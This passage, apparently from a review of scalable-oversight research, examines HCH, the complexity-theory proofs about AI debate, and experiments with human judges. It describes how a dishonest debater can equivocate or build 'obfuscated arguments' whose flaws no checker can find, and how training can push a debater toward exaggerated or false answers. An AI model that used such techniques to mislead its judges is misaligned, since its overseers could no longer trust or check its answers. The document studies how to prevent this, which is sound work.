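Another defence is to rely less on each worker's judgment. Safety researchers could write a detailed manual on how to divide questions and combine answers, test how people use it, and tell workers to ignore messages that don't address the question. At the extreme, the manual becomes an enormous table of prepared responses to every possible question, and workers only look up answers. A manual lets the researchers plan for failures, but it loses some of HCH's appeal because people in the tree have less room to notice problems that the manual's writers missed. A moderate version, with firm rules about messages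 and some freedom to object, looks more promising than either extreme, but nobody knows whether it would work in a tree of a billion people.

### Whose judgement does the user get?

If all three premises held, HCH would give the considered judgement of H, who is usually not the user. Christiano and colleagues hope that as the model learns to make sophisticated decisions, it will also learn the value judgements needed to compare transit designs. One sub-question they list is to "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", which means deciding how much less a benefit matters when it arrives later. The answer depends on whose preferences these are, since a worker in the tree might weigh a year of disruption against thirty years of better trams quite differently from a shopkeeper on the route.

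A conscientious H would try to answer on the residents' behalf. But in the basic scheme the question is fixed at the start, so nobody in the tree can ask the residents anything. Ought suggests running the whole tree again after each reply from the user, with the conversation so far as the new question. The people in the tree could then ask what matters to the user, if any of them thinks to do so.

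## What do the proofs about debate take the correct answer to be?

The strongest claims for debate come from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory problems require. Researchers have proved that a judge with little time can settle extremely hard questions by watching two perfect debaters. The correct answer to a question such as how many prime numbers lie below some limit is a mathematical fact, but when a question depends on human judgement, the proofs take the correct answer to be whatever the full judgement procedure, M(H), would return. They assume that this result is right and show that a judge with little time can reach it through debate.

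### A game with two moves

The proofs deal with yes-or-no questions, which is less restrictive than it seems because longer answers reduce to a series of these. Let L be the set of all questions whose answer is yes. Answering a question then means deciding whether it belongs to L.

The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm called H, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes in an instant. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish. In the 2018 version of the theory, H stands in for the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

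Suppose the question is whether three committee members can all meet on one of three days. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Alice names a day, Bob names a member, and the judge checks that member's diary for that day. Alice wins if the member is free.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | free | busy | free |
| Tuesday | free | free | free |
| Wednesday | busy | free | busy |

The game tree has three branches for Alice's move and three under each for Bob's reply, so there are nine endings. We can find the winner by working backwards. If Alice names Monday, Bob wins by naming Ben. If she names Wednesday, Bob wins by naming Ana or Cleo. If she names Tuesday, Bob has no winning reply, so she names Tuesday and "yes" is the winning answer. If Cleo were busy on Tuesday, Bob could defeat every choice and "no" would win.

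In symbols, Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a day x such that, for every member y, the judge finds y free on x. The judge reads one diary entry out of nine. With 250 days and 1,000 members, the judge would still read only one entry, out of 250,000.

### More moves and harder questions

Each move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With no moves, the judge works alone and can settle only problems that are easy to solve. With one move, Alice can give the judge a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku. A second move lets Bob object to her solution, a third lets Alice answer his objection, and so on.

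Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play in debate settles every problem in PSPACE if the number of moves can grow with the length of the question. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. The proof is short because, by an older theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every", and debate turns that formula into a game.

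Counting primes shows how a short debate can check a long calculation. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. Alice must say how many fall in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to seven. Alice correctly gives four for 1 to 8 but falsely gives three for 9 to 16, so Bob picks the second half. Alice splits it into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12, where only 11 is prime. Alice then claims one prime in each half of that range, and Bob picks 9 and 10. Alice has to name one of them as prime, and the judge checks that it isn't.

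That took four halvings. Covering all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 halvings, and the judge would still only have to add, subtract and test one number at the end. Alice can't win with a false total, because her total for at least one of the halves must then be false too.

This kind of debate also can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by searching the game tree one branch at a time. It would need only enough memory for one branch, which is a transcript short enough for the judge to read.

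Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem gives them hope that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

The halving trick depends on Alice making claims precise enough for Bob to attack. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, found that human debaters could often avoid such precision. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, in which case the displacement doesn't increase, or only the ice, in which case it does but the water needn't spill. The dishonest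 debater could switch meanings depending on which step was attacked, and the honest debater had little space to explain the switch.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to what came later and so can't tell which meaning will be convenient. If the copy's answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning; otherwise, they show the judge the contradiction.

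In the mathematical version, cross-examination helps with calculations whose intermediate steps are too large for the judge to read. The copies' answers work like a huge table that Alice had to fill in before the debate began, and Bob looks for the faulty entry. Cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

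However, Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, because a debater wants its copies to be able to predict its answers but doesn't want its opponent, which is also a copy, to be able to. Barnes and colleagues worried that this could make training unstable.

### How much must the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

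The method is for Alice to write out the result of every step in the calculation and for Bob to point to one wrong step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a calculation with m steps, this takes

log₂ m + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The judge can't do much better. By reading k bits, and using each one to choose the next, a judge can consult at most about 2ᵏ different places across all possible debates. A question whose answer depends on all n of its bits therefore needs at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose places at random would save about three bits at most.

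Their main theorem is that the problems debate can settle with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with some extra advice for the judge, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. The judge therefore needs to read very little to settle any problem that an efficient debate can settle.

But a bit in this model differs from a human judgement, because everyone knows the calculation in advance and each step is a simple logical operation. The paper leaves open how many queries a debate would need if some steps required a person's opinion.

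### What if debaters can only point to facts?

A judge can read so little only because the debaters make broad claims that the opponent has to attack. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game without such claims. The world is a list of facts, and the true answer is a function of those facts, whatever the judge thinks. Both debaters give an answer, then take turns revealing facts until each has revealed N. The judge updates a belief after each fact, and the debater whose answer is closer to the final belief wins. Debaters can't lie about the facts, because the paper assumes the judge would check and punish a lie.

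If the answer depends on at most N facts, the correct answer wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 relevant facts, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible, and for some questions the average error is half the maximum.

Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if all ten of its supports are sound, and each debater can show the judge five things. All ten supports are sound, but the judge starts out thinking that each has an independent 50% chance of being sound. The honest debater shows five sound supports, and the opponent shows five irrelevant details, such as the colour of the paint. Five supports remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A debater who answered "3%" beats one who answered "100%", even though everything the judge saw was true.

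Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs more facts to make its case. They also describe unstable questions, such as whether the number of sound supports is even, where a single unseen support leaves the judge at 50%. In a third kind of difficult question, a dishonest debater can keep raising unlikely problems, each of which takes one turn to raise and several to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

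Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like different people's replies to a survey. Their strengths then add up, each side shows its strongest evidence first, and the only remaining error comes from evidence neither side had time to show.

The model also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If changing who speaks first makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because in the bridge debate the order makes no difference and the answer is still wrong by 97 percentage points.

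The bridge result depends on a naive judge, who treats the revealed facts as if they had been chosen by chance. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent could have shown a damaged support and never did. Letting the debaters make broader claims would also help. Alice could claim that all ten supports are sound, and Bob would have to name a bad one for the judge to inspect. Kovařík and Carey think that such claims are probably critical to debate's success. Their model is therefore more useful as a warning about badly designed debates than as a prediction about all debates.

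### Human judgement as an oracle

So far, the judge has been an algorithm that anyone could run, but nobody has the code for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as an oracle, which takes a small question and returns an answer in one step. Debaters and judges can query the oracle but can't see how it produces its answers.

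They give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan: find the relevant studies, remove any with a clear methodological flaw, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. The plan is the machine M. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that question goes to the human H. The set of questions whose answer is yes is then

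L = {x : M(H) answers yes to x}.

An AI that gives the winning answer gives the one the researcher's plan would produce if someone carried it out in full, and the definition contains no other standard of correctness.

The oracle is also why the theory needs two debaters. A theorem shows that a single untrusted AI can prove any PSPACE result to a fast judge, but the theorem's method fails when the calculation consults an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers. A judge with only one AI would have to check them all, whereas in a debate the opponent can point to a false one.

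Chen and colleagues would still prefer to use a single AI with no opponent. They argue that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. In the 2018 theorem, truthfulness follows from perfect play, so the objection applies mainly to debaters who play imperfectly. Their alternative works for robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then check a sample, and in one version the number of checks is roughly proportional to 1/ε, however long the calculation is. But the single AI is still proving what the calculation would return with this oracle, so the correct answer means the same thing as in debate.

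### Being right means matching the raters

People disagree, so the 2023 paper also considers an oracle that answers with probabilities. In the caffeine example, Alice has to state how likely a human is to say that a particular study is clearly flawed. If Alice says 75% and Bob disputes it, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who say the study is clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

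Now suppose the study is sound, but three in four raters mistake its unusual design for a flaw. Alice still wins by saying 75%. If she said 5% because the study is sound, Bob would object and win. An honest debater in this proof reports what people would say about the study, even when they would be wrong.

The committee game has the same weakness. Suppose the committee can't meet because Cleo has a dental appointment on Tuesday, but Cleo forgot to write it down. Alice names Tuesday, Bob can't find a busy entry, and "yes" wins. The result still meets the theorem's guarantee, because checking all nine entries would give the same answer.

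In another example, in which an AI drafts a long contract, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". They list the case where the oracle answers some questions wrongly as an open problem. In a separate paper, on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent human judgement but also call it the "ground-truth oracle". The oracle can fit both descriptions only if people answer the small questions correctly.

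The correct answer also depends on the choice of M. If the researcher removes only studies with serious flaws, more studies remain and the conclusion may change. The theorem applies to both plans, and each result counts as correct under it. The researcher could instead ask Alice to propose the plan. M would then start with people checking every step and the reasons given for it, but a bad plan that looks convincing at every step would still pass.

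Under the theorems' assumptions, the winning answer equals M(H), so there is no protocol gap. The theorems don't cover the judgement gap, which is the difference between M(H) and the truth. That gap hardly matters when the question is whether a number is prime, since an algorithm can test this reliably, but it matters much more for advice, where people answer most of the small questions.

### Allowing for systematic mistakes

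A majority vote can remove random mistakes but not systematic ones, which most people share. To avoid systematic mistakes, M would have to find a different question. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) states the assumption behind the proofs as "M(H) is safe" and calls it a lot to ask of M.

The institute proposes a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions they get wrong. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. To guard against the human's errors, an extra rule lets Bob overwrite the human's answers to questions that make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

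The rule works because Bob can use it to correct the human's mistakes. If Alice's case depends on Cleo's missing dental appointment, Bob changes that entry to "busy" and wins. With unlimited computing power, Bob knows where every mistake is. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that still holds after any set of changes of that size, including the set that corrects every mistake.

The drawback is that Alice can lose even when her statement is true. Suppose all nine diary entries are correct and Bob may overwrite one of them. Alice names Tuesday, Bob changes one of Tuesday's entries to "busy", and Alice loses even though the committee could have met. Alice needs an argument with some redundancy. If M queries three separate sources about each entry and follows the majority, overwriting one of the 27 answers can't change any entry. Alice can then win by naming Tuesday, but the full procedure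 is three times as long.

In a large debate, the list of answers to overwrite would be too long for Bob to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each question as it comes up. The designers can test Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that it doesn't overwrite answers too often. But Cliff would have to work out much of the debate in advance, and the post doesn't solve this problem.

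### Which questions, and how many errors?

The post also leaves open what μ should be. It could describe the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters ask, and the two may be very different. Suppose people answer one in 1,000 ordinary questions wrongly, and all their mistakes involve one kind of confusing wording. Debaters trained to win might use that wording in almost every debate, and people would then be wrong in nearly all of them.

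Designers could instead use the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask, since they can observe it. They would still have to assume that people usually answer those questions correctly, and more training could change the questions again.

A very broad distribution causes the opposite problem. A comment on the post imagines a debate about whether a computer program ever stops, with an oracle that can answer this for any program. The relevant programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overwrite every answer that Alice needs. In the committee example, suppose μ covers a billion diary entries from across the country. Even if ε is only one in a million, Bob can overwrite 1,000 entries, including all nine that matter, so Alice could never win, whether or not the committee can meet.

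Choosing ε is difficult too, since many of the questions have no known answers. The reply to the reader who raised this objection gave two partial solutions. Researchers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with more expertise and time, and compare them with the ordinary answers. They could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly, though this option "isn't amazing", according to the reply.

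The comparison with expert teams would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but it would miss any mistake the experts share. Raising ε until progress stops shows how much human error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, though people may make more errors than that.

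## Can an honest debater win with limited computation?

The 2018 theorem about debate assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so if Alice's argument contains one false step among a billion, Bob knows which step it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest debater might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps to play this well. Real debaters have limited resources, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

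### Hiding a false step

The number 8,633 isn't prime, because it equals 89 × 97. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. Alice makes nine smaller claims: there is no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on, ending with none from 81 to 92. Eight of these are true. Bob tries the possible divisors, finds 89 and challenges the ninth claim.

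Bob can't do this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. Fast tests show, without revealing a factor, that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. But finding a factor is far too hard for either of them. Bob has to guess which range contains one, and Alice then splits that range in two. After 20 splits, the chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time is about one in a million. If he guesses wrong even once, he ends up disputing a true claim, and Alice wins.

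Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with the computation available. Bob can tell the judge that one of Alice's claims must be false, but Alice can say the same about his proof that the fast test works. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They worried more about ordinary subjects, where honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

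They also gave a method for constructing such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. She then asserts A, and also that A implies F. One of these must be false, but Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way, which gives four claims with one false among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and Alice doesn't need to know which one it is.

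### What happened in the human debates

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question, so they couldn't simply work out the answers themselves. The researchers could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. As far as they could tell, the only way to find the flaw was to look at every claim.

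Honest arguments had the same structure. In two examples the researchers wrote out, less than half of the argument took around 30 claims. At the level where the judge had to decide, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

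These findings show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments would fool a new opponent. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the researchers said they hadn't tested this systematically.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for a checker to find a single flaw or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws. Debate with efficient debaters can then solve only problems in the complexity class MA, where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a checker can verify quickly using some random choices. Experts often know more than they can prove in this way. An experienced mechanic may recognise a fault from the sound of an engine but have no short argument that a customer could check step by step.

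Amplification has a similar problem. The person may divide a question into a tree of sub-questions that the model can't answer, and one bad answer can ruin the result. According to a reply under the post, nobody can always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding all of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

The first response, doubly-efficient debate, keeps Alice from hiding errors by making her write out every step of her argument in a form that people could check. Bob, who has similar computing power, goes through the argument and points to a false step, and the judge checks that step. "Doubly-efficient" means that the debaters need only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

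Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation this way with a constant number of human judgements, however long it is. Alice can't use the trick with ranges, because she would have to show separately that each possible divisor fails, and there are far too many to write down. If she truthfully says that RSA-2048 isn't prime, she can write out the fast test instead.

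The drawback is the length of the argument. In the earlier debate about heating systems, Alice would have to give her evidence for all 180 monthly estimates, and then the evidence for that evidence. The later paper on prover-estimator debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the example of an AI that writes software. The AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Earlier forms of debate take much less work because the debaters can expand only the part in dispute.

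### Letting Bob say how unsure he is

Prover-estimator debate keeps that saving in computation. Alice, the prover, divides the question into claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can settle.

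Suppose Alice splits the search for a factor into ten ranges, of which one contains a factor, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the judge could check it immediately, she would gain 0.1 when the claim was true and lose 0.9 when it was false. Nine times out of ten it is true, so on average she gains

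0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob can therefore win without knowing where the factor is. If all ten claims were true but Bob gave each a probability of only 60%, Alice could pick any of them and gain 0.4.

Two more rules prevent Bob from contradicting his earlier estimates. In each round, the game draws a random set of answers from his estimates, computes what they imply about the claim above, and compares the result with his earlier estimate of that claim. Alice gains if she correctly said whether the earlier estimate was too high or too low. The possible rewards also grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late gains more than she lost before. At the start, Alice gets a small reward if an answer drawn from Bob's estimate for the whole question matches hers.

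Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who wins on average with only limited extra computation. That computation still grows quickly with q, the number of claims in each round, because it contains the factor 2³ᑫ. For ten claims this factor is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but training must still find him.

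### Why small doubts can sink a true argument

Giving Bob this much freedom creates a new problem. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and depends on 50 claims all being true. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one claim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. On his account the conclusion is certainly false, but he gives each claim a 98% chance of being true, which is only two percentage points too low. Alice therefore gains at most 0.02 by challenging one of the claims, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion.

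Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, which limits how much small errors can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each claim is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most

ρ × ε.

This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. The argument with 50 essential claims has ρ = 50. A majority vote in which two thirds of the studies agree has a ρ of about 4, because Bob would have to doubt each supporting study by about 25 percentage points to be sure of overturning it.

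An earlier version of the paper got this condition wrong. It limited errors in conditional probabilities (how likely a claim is given the answers to others). The July 2026 version limits errors in the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the mistake.

With the corrected definition, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium, where ε is a small error allowance. This requires that, on almost all questions, she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it. Stability protects Alice only when she is honest, so Bob can still win if her argument is false and unstable.

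### Checking papers at random

The three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides a question into claims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses at once, or picks one claim at random for further debate.

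They imagine a dispute about whether a statistical assumption is justified. The agreed rule is that it is justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds do, but the majority is actually on the other side. At least the difference between two thirds and one half, or one sixth of all the papers, must then be ones she has described falsely. Bob picks a paper at random from those she says support her, and the chance that he catches her is

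(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

After 16 independent picks, the chance of catching her at least once is about 99%. Bob doesn't need to know in advance which papers are bad.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her. One false entry is enough to reverse the majority, so checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. The new protocol lets Bob win by objecting to the argument instead.

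The measure behind this rule is fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. Each claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, it takes 17 errors to lose the majority, so each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one.

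### Four to the power of three

Real arguments have several levels. The claim that a paper is correct, for example, may depend on 99 other claims. If each claim depends on q others, there are qᵈ claims at the bottom after d levels. Bob follows a random path down and has at least a 1 in qᵈ chance of reaching a false one, so the number of debates needed to catch Alice reliably grows with qᵈ.

| Levels | All the claims (q = 99) | Two-thirds majorities (ρ = 4) | Majorities of 50 to 49 (ρ = 50) |
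|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 125,000 |

With three levels and ρ = 4, about 290 debates give a 99% chance of catching a lie, which takes far less work than examining almost a million claims. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement here, but Li and colleagues note that its running time would still grow with qᵈ.

The saving disappears if every claim is essential, because ρ then equals q. A single debate also gives only a weak signal. Even with two-thirds majorities, a liar could win 63 out of 64 three-level debates, while an honest debater with a stable argument wins all of them.

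### Which equilibrium, and on which questions?

The two protocols also use different kinds of equilibrium. Prover-estimator debate uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. If Alice switches from hiding errors in her calculations to hiding them in her citations, Bob can change his estimates in response, but his old strategy might not work against the new trick. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can keep up.

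The newer protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that works whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a stable argument beats every Bob. If she lies, the same rule for picking claims exposes her whatever the lie, with overwhelming probability over enough debates. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they have not run training experiments.

Prover-estimator debate offers an average-case guarantee, which covers most questions from a given distribution. Under such a guarantee, an assistant could answer 99% of medical questions correctly and still be wrong about nearly all those from people with one rare disease. The newer protocol has a worst-case guarantee, so Bob can expose a false answer to any individual question, including one from a patient with that disease, which is an improvement for unusual users. Like everything else in these proofs, this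 guarantee depends on the judge being right about the last claim.

### True answers that lose

Both protocols reject some correct answers. Suppose a hospital asks whether a program with a million lines of code is free of security holes, and it is. A single bad line would make that answer wrong. Alice could group the lines into files and the files into modules to keep ρ modest at each level, but ρᵈ would still be about a million. If running that many debates is infeasible, she can't win with this argument. If the program did have a hole, the correct answer would be much easier to defend, because one hole proves it, and ρ would be 1.

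For such questions, debate may train Alice to give an answer that is worse than none. Suppose that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, the rules allow only one level of division, and the limit on ρ is 4. If Alice reports the exact figure, Bob objects and she always loses. If she exaggerates and claims 66, only 16 of those are false, so she passes a single random check about 76% of the time. She could also give the wrong answer, claiming that 66 papers are against the assumption, and pass about 74% of the time. With 16 checks, each lie would succeed only about 1% of the time, but reporting the exact figure would never succeed. The guarantee of honesty doesn't apply here because Alice has no stable argument for the right answer.

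In prover-estimator debate, developers would have some warning when Alice can't find stable arguments that she knows how to defend, because her average reward falls below a known level. Developers could then decline to use the model's answers on that kind of question. But an average doesn't identify the individual user whose correct answer was delicate.

Both protocols exclude unstable arguments, which depend on many vague human judgements and fail if any one of them is wrong. Their designers say people should distrust such an argument even when its conclusion is true. If people judge each claim correctly 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they get 50 essential claims right is only about 61%. By contrast, a conclusion that rests on a 66 to 33 majority of judgements would survive 16 mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that their protocol can't tell true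 unstable arguments from false ones, so accepting the true ones would mean accepting the false ones too.

This defence works well for evidence like a body of medical studies, and less well when the individual claims are precise. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but people don't distrust them for that reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and using debate for the rest. Alice can also make some arguments more stable by adding evidence. For software, she could supply overlapping tests, so that doubts about one test wouldn't matter much. She needs only one stable argument, and training gives her a reason to look for it. But she may know that an answer is right and have only an unstable argument for it.

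### Could better rules rescue them?

Li and colleagues prove that changing the rules alone won't help. Suppose an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every claim at the bottom needs a separate human judgement. Then any method needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ to check the argument reliably. With three levels and ρ = 50, a method needs at least 100,000 judgements to be right at least 90% of the time. This minimum includes judgements that Bob obtains himself, and it applies even if he is honest and can see the whole argument.

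In the proof, the conclusion of a sensitive argument can be reversed by any of many different small sets of mistakes. A checker who makes only m queries must miss most of these sets. For at least one set, the chance of noticing any difference is at most m/ρᵈ.

The problem remains if the opponent is removed. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) check a single AI by returning it to an earlier state between questions, so that it can't adjust its answers to fit one another. In a test with the handwritten-digit judge from the 2018 debate experiment, the checker needed a median of about 76 queries, even for a calculation that contained 67 million. But the method, like the earlier protocol by Chen and colleagues, works only for robust calculations, and Li and colleagues show that robustness implies a limit on ρ.

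The lower bound applies as long as the proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, or black box. Other results in complexity theory get around such limits by using the internal workings of a computation. For a person, that would mean something like reading the code behind their judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

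## How often do judges of debates reach the right verdict?

The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. To measure how often people and AI models judge correctly, researchers stage debates about questions whose answers they already know and count the correct verdicts. The debaters are people or ordinary language models, none of them trained to win over the judge, so they may miss weaknesses that a trained debater would find.

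### Early experiments

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. A year later, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which an expert argues for one answer with no opponent. The experts could read a text that the judges couldn't see, and the judges were more accurate after debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can point to that evidence.

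In 2024, Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with language models as debaters. A study by Kenton and colleagues that year included questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those questions, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered without one, according to the review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage on reading questions weakens when the judge can see the text. Some of the early gains therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

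A tenant who hasn't read a 40-page lease would benefit from a debater who quotes the right clause. The early experiments gave less support for the idea that debate makes reasoning easier to check, which is the help a patient needs when they have all their test results but can't interpret them.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In many of these studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time, however capable the AI was. A real assistant usually gives the answer it rates best. Open consultancy allows this by letting the AI choose which answer to defend. A judge can then match the AI's accuracy by always believing it, which makes open consultancy a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

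In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, the freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, often because they found nothing to contradict those answers.

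That experiment had no debaters, but a smaller one by the same team did. GPT-3.5 alone got 75% of questions right, people who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also read a short argument for each answer got 73%. We can learn little about free-form debate from such brief exchanges. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies free-form debate itself.

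Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known result from 2022, in which people who chatted with an AI outperformed both unassisted people and the AI alone. On factual questions, people were right most often when they sent the AI no messages. They may have answered the questions they could and trusted the AI on the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to three yes-or-no questions out of ten and guesses the other seven, while an AI is right 70% of the time on each. The person expects 6.5 correct answers and the AI expects 7. Together they expect

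3 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9.

The pair beats both of its members although nobody has checked any of the AI's reasoning. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the person adds almost nothing and catches none of its errors on the seven unfamiliar questions. (This explanation doesn't fit the other task in the 2022 study, which asked about stories that participants had no time to read.)

### Debates that changed people's minds

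Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater spoke three times, in about 100 words.

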